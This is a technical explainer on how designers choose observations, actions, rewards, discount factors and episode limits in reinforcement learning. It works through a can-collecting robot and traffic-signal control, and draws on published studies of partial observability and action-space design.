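# Specifying states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning by trial and error, and why the results are often suboptimal

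## What the designer has to specify, and three ways to fall short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings, called the environment, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm uses this experience to adjust the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The method has produced strong players of backgammon and Go, as well as controllers for robots. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments researchers use to train agents, gives motor torques, calls to other programs and pieces of generated text as examples of actions.

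Before learning starts, the designer decides what the agent observes, what it can do and what earns reward. The designer also decides how often the agent acts, how much a delay reduces the value of a reward and when an attempt (an episode) ends. Together these decisions make up the specification. According to the survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), they are usually the first problem in a new application, yet many papers assume they have already been made. Most designers make them by trial and error, and the resulting agents often perform worse than they could have.

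### A robot that collects cans

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, has a small example that is enough to introduce the basic terms. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and in each period it can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or go back to its base and recharge. The textbook leaves most of the numbers open, so take these:

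- Searching brings in 3 cans. A search that starts on a high battery leaves the battery low half the time. A search that starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and then the robot brings in nothing and someone has to rescue and recharge it, which costs 3 points.
- Waiting brings in 1 can and uses no power.
- Recharging brings in nothing and restores the battery to high.

Formally, this is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The states here are the two battery levels, and the set of available actions is called the action space. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function gives the number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and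 action, not on earlier history. If the battery wore out with age, the state would also have to include the battery's age.

The state is the full situation of the environment. What the agent receives is an observation, which may be only a part or a summary of the state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for what it observes. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, the sum of rewards in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

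G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The designer also has a measure of success in mind, the task metric M. For the robot, M is the average per period of cans collected minus 3 for every rescue. The best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. The robot then searches for two periods on average, collects 6 cans and recharges for a third period, so it scores 2. A robot that always searches starts half its periods on a high battery and earns 3 in each. In the other half, the cans it collects and the rescue penalties cancel out, so it scores 1.5. A robot that always waits scores 1.

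In this example the reward and the task metric count the same things, but often they differ. A natural metric for many tasks is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Used as a reward, this metric is sparse, meaning zero on most steps, and sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how designers therefore tend to replace them with dense rewards, which give a signal on most steps. The agent then maximises a different quantity from the one the designer cares about.

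### What the world fixes and what a person chooses

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* distinguishes the environment, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, from the task, which adds a reward and an end point. One environment can then support any number of tasks. This distinction is sensible for sorting existing benchmarks, but it treats the states and actions as given by the world, which is only partly true for someone with a new problem.

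The environment determines how fast the battery drains and where people leave their cans, but the designer decided that the agent would see two battery levels instead of a percentage, and that "search" would be one action instead of a long series of wheel movements. Sutton and Barto also ask how to define the actions in driving. They could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, the driver's muscle twitches, or choices of where to go.

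The transition probabilities depend on both the world and these choices. Once "search" is an action, the navigation software that carries it out becomes part of the environment, including its faults. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), a position paper about robotics, equates designing a robot's action space with choosing its low-level controller.

The designer has to choose the reward, even when it looks like a measurement. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that plans database queries. The state summarises the tables involved, and each action joins two of them. For the reward, the designer can run the finished plan and time it, or use a cost model's estimate. An agent that trains on the estimate will also learn from the estimate's errors.

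The choice of discount factor, γ, can change which policy is best. Formally, the discount factor belongs to the environment, but Booth and colleagues point out that practitioners typically pick it to give the algorithm a workable horizon. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery. Waiting forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ). Recharging and then following the best policy has a return of 3γ/[(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2)]. Recharging is better only if γ is above 0.4. With a smaller γ, the best policy under the written specification is to wait forever with a low battery, collecting 1 can per period when 2 were possible.

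### Why theory does not make the choice

Reinforcement learning has strong guarantees, and it is worth seeing what they apply to. In a process with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, let v(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s. These values are the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, the robot's values are 20.69 for a high battery and 18.62 for a low one. On a low battery, recharging is worth 0.9 × 20.69 = 18.62, waiting 17.76 and searching 17.69, so recharging is optimal. Under suitable conditions, several learning algorithms provably converge to this solution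 without knowing the probabilities in advance.

But a person specified the states, the actions, the rewards and γ, and the equation has no term for what that person wanted. If the designer rewards the robot for cans but forgets to account for rescues, constant searching becomes optimal, because it collects 2.25 cans per period against 2 for the careful policy. Every theorem still holds. On average, the robot now runs out of battery once in four periods, and its score on M is 1.5.

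Sutton and Barto write that the representation of states and actions can strongly affect performance, and that such choices are "at present more art than science". Their book offers some advice on these choices but concentrates on how to learn once they are made. They give a firmer rule for rewards, which should convey what the designer wants achieved and not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to do so and still lose the game. Yet they also say that in practice designers often arrive at a reward by "an informal trial-and-error search", and adjust it whenever the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing.

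Research has given these choices relatively little attention. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most studies use established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, whereas in a real application the reward is a major factor in whether the project succeeds. Cai and colleagues surveyed work on data systems and found that many researchers had formulated their decision process by experiment and experience. Many also left out the tests that would have justified it, such as changing one element while holding the others fixed. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) still called environment design underexplored, while noting a consensus that it affects how well training goes.

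### Three gaps

When a trained agent disappoints, people say that its policy is suboptimal, and the word can mean several things. It helps to keep separate accounts. The split below is a bookkeeping device and not an established result. It compares the scores of four policies on the task metric M, with made-up numbers:

| Policy | Score on M |
|---|---|
| Best policy with full information and every possible action | 100 |
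| Best policy with the chosen observations and actions | 80 |
| Policy that maximises the written reward | 50 |
| Policy that training actually produced | 45 |

Shortfall = (100 − 80) + (80 − 50) + (50 − 45) = 20 + 30 + 5 = 55

The 20 points are the interface gap. No reward or algorithm can raise the agent's score above 80, because the agent lacks some information or action it would need. An agent that scores 80 is doing as well as possible with the information and actions it has, and is suboptimal only compared with an agent that can see and do more.

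The 30 points are the reward gap. Here the agent could have done better with the observations and actions it had, but the reward favoured something else. By the written reward its policy is optimal. (If several policies tie for the highest return and differ on M, the 50 is a range and not a single number.)

Only the last 5 points, the learning gap, are due to suboptimality in the textbook sense, meaning that the algorithm failed to find the policy with the highest return. The cause may be too little training, too little exploration or bad luck. Runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can produce very different results.

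The interface gap and the reward gap cannot be negative, because each compares the best of a set of policies with a member of that set, but the learning gap can be. If the robot that earns reward only for cans stops training early, while it still recharges on a low battery, it scores 2 on M. The policy that maximises its reward scores 1.5, so the learning gap is −0.5. Likewise, if the trained agent in the table had scored 60, the three gaps would sum to 20 + 30 − 10 = 40. In such cases, a better algorithm or a longer run would make the agent worse at the job.

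The can-collecting robot also shows why the three explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a robot searches all the time, keeps running out of charge and scores 1.5. It may have no battery gauge or other sign of its charge, in which case 1.5 is the best it can score. It may have a gauge but a reward that leaves out rescues. Or the gauge and reward may both be fine, but training ended before the robot learned that recharging leads to more reward. Each case needs a different repair, even though the behaviour and score are the same.

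Real experiments can be lopsided in the same way. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) presents LIMEN, a program that searches for observations and rewards. One set of tests limited it to one or the other. On a grid-world task of medium difficulty, searching only for rewards reached 2% success with the default observations, while searching only for observations reached 99%. On a tracking task for a robot arm, searching only for observations failed entirely, while searching only for rewards reached 71%.

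The arm's failure looks more like a learning gap than a reward gap. The arm's original reward was sparse, and a policy that maximised it would presumably have done the task, but the algorithm got too little signal to find that policy. A new reward can therefore fix a failure even when the old one specified the task correctly. The grid-world result is harder to classify, because the success rates of trained agents do not show how well the best possible policy could do with the default observations. Those observations may have lacked the necessary information, or they may have held it in a form that the algorithm could not use.

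### The usual loop

In practice, the designer chooses observations, actions and a reward, trains an agent, looks at its score and behaviour, then changes something and trains again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Programs can now run parts of this loop, and the one in *FARL* (2026) searches over observations, rewards, learning algorithms and training settings. But a training run directly measures only the last number in the table, the 45, so each revision depends on a guess about which gap is largest. The choices also interact. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* describes choosing the reward, observations and actions together as a non-convex optimisation problem. This means that a designer who improves one thing at a time can get stuck at a combination that no small change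 improves, even though a much better one exists.

In a study that Sutton and Barto recount, Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) tested and revised almost every element of the specification while training a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first gave a reward at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This reward was close to the task metric, but the agent did not learn from it in flights of realistic length. They tried other signals, and learning went best with a reward at every step that combined the speed and acceleration of the rising air. Of the observations they tried, vertical wind acceleration and the twisting force on the wings worked best together, while temperature helped little. They conjectured after the experiments that this pair worked best because together the two observations indicate how the updraught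 changes in two directions. Control over the angle of attack, one of the two things the agent could adjust, did not help it stay inside a column of rising air. They also varied the discount factor, and the glider gained the most height at 0.99.

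## Analysing the domain before any training

A traffic engineer could explain in an afternoon some things that would otherwise take an expensive training run to discover. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that constructing the decision process requires both people who know the domain and people who know the algorithms, and considers how best to draw out the experts' knowledge an open question.

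Most of the analysis consists of answering six questions. What counts as success, and can anyone measure it? Which facts decide the right action? What does the equipment allow? When does an episode end? How far into the future do an action's consequences extend? Who else is acting?

### Success, facts and equipment

The first step is to define a success metric, because every later comparison depends on it. For the can-collecting robot, the metric was the number of cans collected minus a penalty for rescues. Someone has to be able to measure it, at least in tests, and to score the current method, since the agent has to beat that score. If the metric leaves out something that matters, the designer will tune the reward to raise the score and keep the wrong agent.

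A designer can check for missing facts by describing to an expert two situations that would look identical to the agent and asking whether the right action is the same in both. For example, the right action differs between a full battery and an empty one, so a robot that can't tell them apart needs a gauge. A missing fact lowers the best score that any policy could reach with the chosen observations and actions. But too much information is also a problem because, as Cai and colleagues note, a complicated state makes both training and use more demanding.

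Equipment limits what the agent can observe and do. A sensor may count passing cars but not waiting ones, and a safety controller may block a command. A simulator has none of these limits unless the designer builds them in, so the designer may discover a forgotten limit only on the real machine. The designer must still choose a set of actions within these limits, and Taylor describes several ways to choose badly. A large action set slows learning, but a small one can rule out the best behaviour. Very low-level actions make the agent learn things the designer could have provided, while very high-level ones prevent fine adjustment.

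The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), which draws many of its examples from drone and communication networks, lists similar problems that engineers face: partial observability, conflicting objectives, safety constraints and conditions that drift after deployment.

### When an episode ends

An episode can end because the task is over or because the designer wants to start a new attempt. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) distinguishes the two in describing a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The episode terminates if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off the edge of the display, and a separate time limit cuts it off after 300 steps.

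A time limit that the agent cannot observe distorts what it learns, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. Their simplest example has two places, A and B. The agent starts in A, where staying gives a reward of 0. Jumping to B gives 1, but each later step in B gives −1, and the agent cannot return to A. In an episode of ten steps, jumping on the last step gives a total of 1, while jumping on the first gives 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that observes the time left can wait until the last step to jump. Without that information, it cannot tell the ten steps apart, so its best policy is to stay in A for a total of 0.

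Here the missing clock creates an interface gap. It can also create a learning gap, because many algorithms estimate values by bootstrapping. They move the value of a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. At the end of an episode, they use the reward alone. If an invisible time limit ends the episode, the same state has different targets on different visits, and its estimated value settles between them.

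Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with episodes of three steps. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50 and reaching another gave 20. Each move gave −1, and standing still gave 0. For cells not next to a goal, only two updates in three included the value of the next cell. With γ = 0.99, the learned value of such a cell was therefore −1 plus 0.66 times the value of its best neighbour. A cell beside the 50-point corner had a value of 49, so a cell two moves away from that corner gets 31.3, one three moves away 19.7, and one four moves away 12.0. But an agent that starts four moves away and heads for the corner collects −3 without reaching it, because the episode ends after three steps. The trained agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was out of reach. The best policy in this grid did not need to know the time remaining, so the error came entirely from the learning.

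The right fix for a time limit depends on why the limit exists. If the real task stops at a fixed time, the agent should observe the time left. If the limit only serves to give the agent varied practice, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping from the value of the last state, as though the episode had continued. When a simulated one-legged robot could observe the time left, it threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, in a jump after which it would have fallen. With continued bootstrapping, it learned from training episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

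Many agents without a clock still do fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest this may be because the time limit is so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or because something else in the observations, such as distance covered, indicates the time.

### How far ahead consequences reach

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.9 it keeps about 0.003%, which is negligible for most purposes. If an important consequence arrives n steps after the decision and should keep half its value, a designer can set γ = 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.993 for 100 steps.

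The calculation is in steps, not seconds, so if the designer lets the agent decide ten times as often, γ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.999 to cover the same stretch of time. Too low a value can make the wrong behaviour optimal, as with the robot that waited forever on a low battery. A high value causes difficulty too, because the return then depends on more events, many of them random. It also makes an unobserved time limit more harmful. On several of Pardo and colleagues' robot tasks, learning without observing the time levelled off at γ = 0.99 and often failed badly at γ = 1.

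Finally, people, controllers or other learning agents may respond to what the agent does. If the designer treats them as a fixed part of the environment, the agent learns a policy that suits their behaviour during training, and that policy may stop working when they adapt.

### A single traffic junction

Traffic lights are a good case for this kind of analysis because engineers understood junctions long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them. If the goal at a single junction is a low average travel time, the first difficulty is that a car's travel time is not known until the car has left, while the agent needs a reward at every step.

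Queueing theory offers a substitute. John Little proved in 1961 that, for long-run averages,

mean number present = arrival rate × mean time in the system

If an average of 40 vehicles are at the junction and 0.5 arrive per second, then by Little's law the average vehicle spends 40 / 0.5 = 80 seconds there. The lights do not change how many vehicles arrive (unless drivers choose other routes because of them), so fewer vehicles present means shorter trips. The vehicles present can also be counted at any moment. The law requires a steady average, which does not exist when more traffic arrives than the junction can serve, because the queue keeps growing.

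The same law applies to the waiting vehicles. If 25 of the 40 are waiting, the average vehicle waits for 50 seconds and drives for 30. As long as the driving time is the same under every policy, minimising the queue and minimising the number of vehicles present are the same goal.

In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) used this kind of reasoning to build a controller. They objected that earlier designers had combined queue length, waiting time, delay and other measures into a reward with ad hoc weights. Such a reward was not guaranteed to minimise travel time, and small changes in the weights could change the results dramatically. Some designers had also given the agent images of the junction, amounting to thousands of numbers, without asking whether it needed them.

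Their own reward was minus the total queue length. In each second, every standing vehicle adds one second to the total waiting time, so for N vehicles

mean travel time = (sum of queue lengths over all seconds) / N + road length / free speed

The last term is constant, so with γ = 1 the policy with the highest return also has the shortest mean travel time. With a lower γ this is only approximately true. The result also requires steps of equal length. Suppose ten vehicles are waiting and the designer subtracts the queue length from the reward once per decision. The penalty is then about 40 points a minute with 15-second greens and about 10 with 60-second greens, so the reward favours long greens even though the queue is the same.

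For observations, they used the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase, meaning the set of lights that are green. They showed that with steady traffic these are enough to predict what happens next. The agent could only keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order.

In simulations with recorded traffic from 12 junctions in two Chinese cities and Los Angeles, this controller had the shortest travel time at every junction. The best earlier learning system, IntelliLight, had a more elaborate state and reward. At one Los Angeles junction the simple design averaged 42 seconds against IntelliLight's 90, though at one of the Chinese junctions the difference was only 32 against 36. On artificial steady traffic the simple design also learned in half as many iterations, 2,880 instead of about 5,760. Zheng and colleagues then varied the design on the steady traffic:

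| Observations, besides the phase | Quantity the reward penalises | Mean travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per lane | Queue length | 31.7 |
| Vehicles per lane and queue length | Queue length | 37.9 |
| Vehicles per lane and image | Queue length | 38.3 |
| Waiting time | Queue length | 59.9 |
| Vehicles per lane | Number of vehicles | 33.2 |
| Vehicles per lane | Delay | 105.6 |

Penalising the number of vehicles worked almost as well as penalising the queue, as Little's law suggests. The second and third rows are more surprising. Extra observations cannot lower the best achievable performance, because a policy can ignore them, so the additional six seconds must be a learning gap. The figures do not include a spread over seeds, so a difference of a second or two may mean nothing.

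### What later traffic studies found

*CoordLight* (2026), a system for whole networks, still uses queue length as a reward, and adds the queues on outgoing lanes because neighbouring junctions affect one another. But queue length is not always the best choice. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester, keeping the observations and the algorithm the same. They trained ten agents on each reward, kept the best and measured mean waiting time. At the highest demand, the mean wait was 14.3 seconds with a reward for average speed, scaled by an estimate of demand, and 16.2 seconds with queue length. It was 27.9 seconds with a conventional controller that extends green lights when it detects vehicles.

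They suggest that rewarding speed worked better because cars creeping forward in heavy traffic lose time but are not counted in the queue. If so, the weak point in the formula above is its assumption that a car is either standing or travelling freely. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also reports good results from rewarding movement at a simple two-phase junction, where some other rewards shortened travel time but reduced throughput, increased emissions or made control unstable. For a city that cares about emissions, travel time alone would therefore be the wrong answer to the question about success.

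Throughput, the number of vehicles that clear the junction, sounds like a sensible reward and was the worst in Manchester, at 55.7 seconds. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, provides figures that help to explain why. Over a simulated day at a junction in Kuwait, fixed-time lights, a controller that responds to queues and a learned controller served 36,223, 36,227 and 36,228 vehicles. Their average delays were 50.7, 41.5 and 27.2 seconds. Nearly every car that arrives eventually leaves, so the day's throughput barely depends on the policy. (This does not explain the result at Manchester's highest demand, which was slightly more than the junction could serve.)

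The learned controller's reward combined throughput with penalties for queues and waiting time. When Alsaqabi removed both penalties, delay rose by 175.5%, well above the delay with the fixed-time lights. Removing only the queue penalty raised delay by 17.5%, and removing only the waiting penalty raised it by 10.3%. The 10.3% increase seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that adding waiting time to a queue-based reward did not help. The studies differ in algorithm, traffic and actions, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

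The real junctions also limited what the agent could do and observe. In Manchester it could request only two of the four stages (a stage is a group of lights that turn green together). The controller passed through another automatically, and the remaining one served pedestrians, whom the study left out. In Kuwait the phases came in a fixed order and the agent chose only how long each green lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds. Alsaqabi describes the observations as measurable in practice, but they include the queue and the accumulated waiting time on each lane, while the sensors at the junction count passing vehicles. Someone would first have to estimate the queues and waiting times from those counts.

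Many studies are less careful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises many designs for still simplifying signal timing, and researchers for often comparing them with fixed-time lights even though responsive controllers are normal practice. In Kuwait, changing the comparison reduced the reported improvement from 46% to 34%.

The agents at the two junctions had very different horizons. The Manchester agent used γ = 0.8 and could extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time, so during an extension a reward lost half its value in about two seconds. The Kuwait agent used γ = 0.995 and each decision covered a whole green, so the same loss took at least 41 minutes. Both agents beat the conventional controllers. Some foresight seems necessary, since performance fell markedly when Zheng and colleagues set γ to 0, but the exact horizon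 is probably less important when the reward immediately reflects a growing queue.

### What analysis cannot settle

Analysis can show that a reward specifies the right goal, but not how fast a given algorithm will learn from it. In the Manchester study, one reward penalised the time that vehicles spent standing, which was the task metric itself. At the highest demand, it led to a standing time of 26.3 seconds, ten more than the queue reward. After seeing the results, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggested that this may be because standing time carries information about earlier steps, whereas a queue describes a single moment.

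Observations raise the same problem. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The relevant facts are clearly the map, the current city and the cities already visited, but there are several ways to encode them for a neural network and several algorithms to choose from. Even small changes to the network or the training settings can affect whether learning is stable. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* cites work on simulated walking in which the control frequency and the rule for ending an episode also significantly influenced training.

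Sometimes analysis is possible but not worth the effort. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) trained an agent to control lane markings as well as lights, and some changes from one setting to another were harmful. Listing them all in advance would have been inefficient, so the designers watched the animated simulation during training and banned harmful changes as they saw them. They also trained a version that penalised the agent for these changes instead of banning them, and it learned almost as quickly.

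## Choosing what the agent observes and what it can do

Analysing a domain usually turns up more facts and possible controls than an agent needs. Leaving one out may lower the best score on the task metric that any policy could reach with the remaining observations and actions, and no choice of reward can make up for that. But including everything slows learning, because the agent has to find out by experience which observations matter and what each action does.

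### Two cells that look alike

Suppose three cells lie in a row with the goal in the middle. The agent starts in the left or right cell with equal probability and can move left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The agent cannot observe which outer cell it is in. The task metric is the number of steps to the goal, and an episode stops after 20 steps.

| What the agent has | Best policy | Mean steps to the goal |
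|---|---|---|
| Full information | Move towards the goal | 1 |
| Memory of its last move | Try one direction, then the other | 1.5 |
| No memory, but random choices | Flip a coin at every step | 2 |
| No memory and no random choices | Always make the same move | 10.5 |

With a fixed move, the agent reaches the goal in 1 step from one side and uses up all 20 allowed steps from the other, so it averages 10.5. Without a limit, the average would be infinite. An agent that moves left with probability p needs an average of 1/p steps from the right cell and 1/(1 − p) from the left cell. The mean of the two is lowest at p = ½, a coin flip, and the 20-step limit hardly affects this. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) makes the same point about an agent trying to reach a printer.

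The agent would learn nothing from a bonus for moving towards the goal, because it would earn the bonus as often for moving left as for moving right. A designer who sees the score of 10.5 may well blame the reward and add such a bonus anyway. But no policy without memory can do better than 2 steps, and getting to 1.5 or 1 takes a memory or a sensor.

The loss can be much larger than a few steps. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) constructed an environment with two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves it in place. The two actions swap roles between the states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart can get a return of 10. An agent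 that always takes the same action at best gains 1 on its first step and then loses 1 on every later step, for a return of −8. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability averages 0, and one that alternates between them gets at least 8.

In general, the best fixed action earns 2γR/(1 − γ) less than the best policy with full information, and this gap grows without limit as R grows. Confusing just two states can therefore reduce the return by any amount. Singh and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for the common hope that performance would decline gradually as observations became less complete.

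They also showed that hidden differences between states can make the algorithm learn the wrong values, which adds a learning gap to the interface gap. Suppose two situations lead to states that look alike, but a reward reliably follows only one of them. A simple bootstrapping algorithm estimates each situation's value from the value of the next state, so it gives both the same value. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can settle on values that depend on how the agent explored during training. With full information, the final values don't depend on exploration, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

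Allowing random choices helps, but an even split is not always best. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state example in which the best probability is about 0.39. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every problem. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this result, which is due to Littman, and notes that memoryless policies can still do fairly well in many such domains. Allowing memory does not make the search easier in general. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that finding the optimal policy is then PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe to be harder still.

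Designers often give the agent a short memory by combining recent observations with the current one. In Atari ball games, for example, a single image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the standard set-up gives the agent the last four images together. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, varied the number of images for DQN, a widely used deep-learning version of Q-learning, and the scores changed a great deal. Castro argues that the screen, which researchers often treat as the state of the game, is only an observation.

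### What experiments on observations found

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, changed the observations in four simulated control tasks and kept the actions, rewards and learning algorithm the same, with ten random seeds for each version. In the three tasks with a walking or running figure, an agent given only the readings that a real robot could easily supply (joint angles and speeds, orientation and acceleration) learned most slowly on average. Adding the body's height and velocity helped noticeably. Adding the previous observation and action helped a little, mostly when the agent had only those basic readings, perhaps because a second reading lets the agent estimate some of what it cannot observe directly.

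How much a missing observation matters depends on the task, even with the same equipment. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes a physical experiment in which agents learned to increase or reduce drag in a fluid. Agents trained to maximise drag hardly improved without measurements of the flow. Agents trained to minimise it learned good policies with or without those measurements, though results varied more without them.

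*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent trained to remove obstacles from the ground with an excavator succeeded less than 10% of the time when it observed only the depth of the terrain. The shape of the ground did not reliably show where the obstacle was. The full design also gave the agent a map that labelled the obstacle.

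Some observations speed up learning even though they add no new information. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) gave simulated walkers the positions of their joints in space, which the agent could in principle work out from the joint angles. A three-dimensional humanoid learned faster with this information but performed no better in the end, while a simpler two-legged walker gained almost nothing. Adding a clock signal for the rhythm of the gait also helped a one-legged hopper learn faster without changing its final performance.

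Intuition about what an agent needs to observe can be wrong. Many hand-designed walking controllers depend on knowing which feet touch the ground, but adding this information made little difference in Kim and Ha's experiments. When Reda and colleagues removed it from the observations of four robots, those with one, two and four points of contact did just as well, but a four-legged robot with six points of contact did worse.

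Extra observations can also impair learning. When Kim and Ha added the distance travelled to the hopper's observations, it learned markedly more slowly, whereas adding random numbers, a frame counter and the time had no noticeable effect. They suspect that an observation is harmful when it dominates early learning but is irrelevant in the long run. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (a 2026 study of robot manipulation) split control between a high-level and a low-level policy. Removing the object's position from the low-level policy's observations generally sped up learning and raised the final success rate.

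A test for harmful observations can itself mislead. Kim and Ha took a trained hopper, replaced one observation at a time with random values from its usual range, and measured the score again:

| Share of inputs switched off at random in training | Normal score | Score with distance scrambled | Score with forward speed scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,051 | 1,451 | 529 |
| 1% | 2,685 | 983 | 684 |

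In the first row, the hopper does better with its distance scrambled, which correctly indicates that distance is harmful. In the second row, scrambling the distance ruins the hopper's performance, probably because it had learned to rely on an observation it would have done better without. A designer who tested only this higher-scoring policy would conclude that distance was essential. The designer would have to train again without distance to find out whether it was.

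How the designer expresses a fact can matter as much as whether to include it. In a task where a robot pushed objects of various shapes, *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) normally described the object's shape and target relative to the object. When the designers used fixed room coordinates instead, learning failed. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026), the task was to move a point on a cable-like object to a target. The paper reports better learning when the agent observed points on the object relative to the gripper instead of the robot's base, though with only two seeds.

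Kim and Ha, by contrast, saw no notable difference between two coordinate systems. They had subtracted the walker's horizontal position in both, so the agent didn't have to relearn the same gait at every place along the track, which may be why the choice mattered so little.

Training can also use information that the finished machine does not need. Many algorithms train two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good the situation is, and only the actor is needed after training. In the cable study, the critic received information available only in the simulator, while the actor received only what the real robot could observe. This worked better than giving both the same observations. The extra information can make the critic's estimates more accurate, but the best achievable performance still depends on what the actor observes.

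### Turning to face a target

Actions involve the same trade-off. Suppose a game character has to face a target to within 5 degrees. The target can be in any direction, and the character can only turn left or right by a fixed angle.

| Size of each turn | Targets it can ever face | Mean turns needed | Mean turns before first facing the target, turning at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | One third | 3 | 24 |
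| 10 degrees | All | 9 | 216 |
| 1 degree | All | 86 | 20,000 |

(The last two figures for 30-degree turns count only the targets that the character can face.)

With 30-degree turns, the character has 12 possible headings. Each covers 10 degrees of targets, so together they cover 120 of 360 degrees, and the success rate can be at most one third. With 10-degree turns, the character can succeed every time. This is also possible with 1-degree turns, but even the best policy then needs almost ten times as many turns.

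The last column shows why small steps slow down learning. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it often undoes its own turns, and the time it takes to reach a target grows roughly with the square of the number of steps to it. If the only reward is for facing the target, an agent with 1-degree turns typically makes thousands of turns before its first reward. But if the task required accuracy to half a degree, 10-degree turns would reach only a tenth of the targets, so the designer would need 1-degree turns.

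In theory, the best solution is a continuous action that lets the agent choose any angle, because it would then need only one turn. In video games, however, experiments with continuous control have produced poor results.

### Removing actions in video games

In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) tested the changes that researchers and competition winners usually make to a game's controls: removing actions, replacing continuous controls with a few fixed settings, and turning combinations of buttons into single actions. They say the turning rate needs tuning, for the reasons in the example above.

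In the simplest test, Get-To-Goal, a player had to reach a goal in a flat area. Agents that steered like a tank, by turning and driving forwards or backwards, learned more slowly than agents that could move directly up, down, left or right. Adding buttons for moving backwards and sideways slowed learning further. Agents with continuous control learned the slowest of all with one software library, but with another they learned faster than agents with tank controls. At least part of the difficulty therefore came from how the software implemented continuous actions.

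In Obstacle Tower, a game of climbing through randomly generated floors, every agent that could move backwards learned more slowly. Going backwards cancels going forwards, so an agent that tries actions at random makes little progress.

The results in the shooting game Doom were the opposite. Kanervisto and colleagues compared four sets of buttons. The smallest allowed only moving forward and turning left, plus attacking in the scenario with enemies. The larger sets added turning right, then moving backwards, then moving sideways. In the two harder scenarios, gathering medical kits in a maze and fighting enemies, agents with more buttons did better. An agent that can only turn left can still face any direction, but slowly, which limits how well it can perform when time matters.

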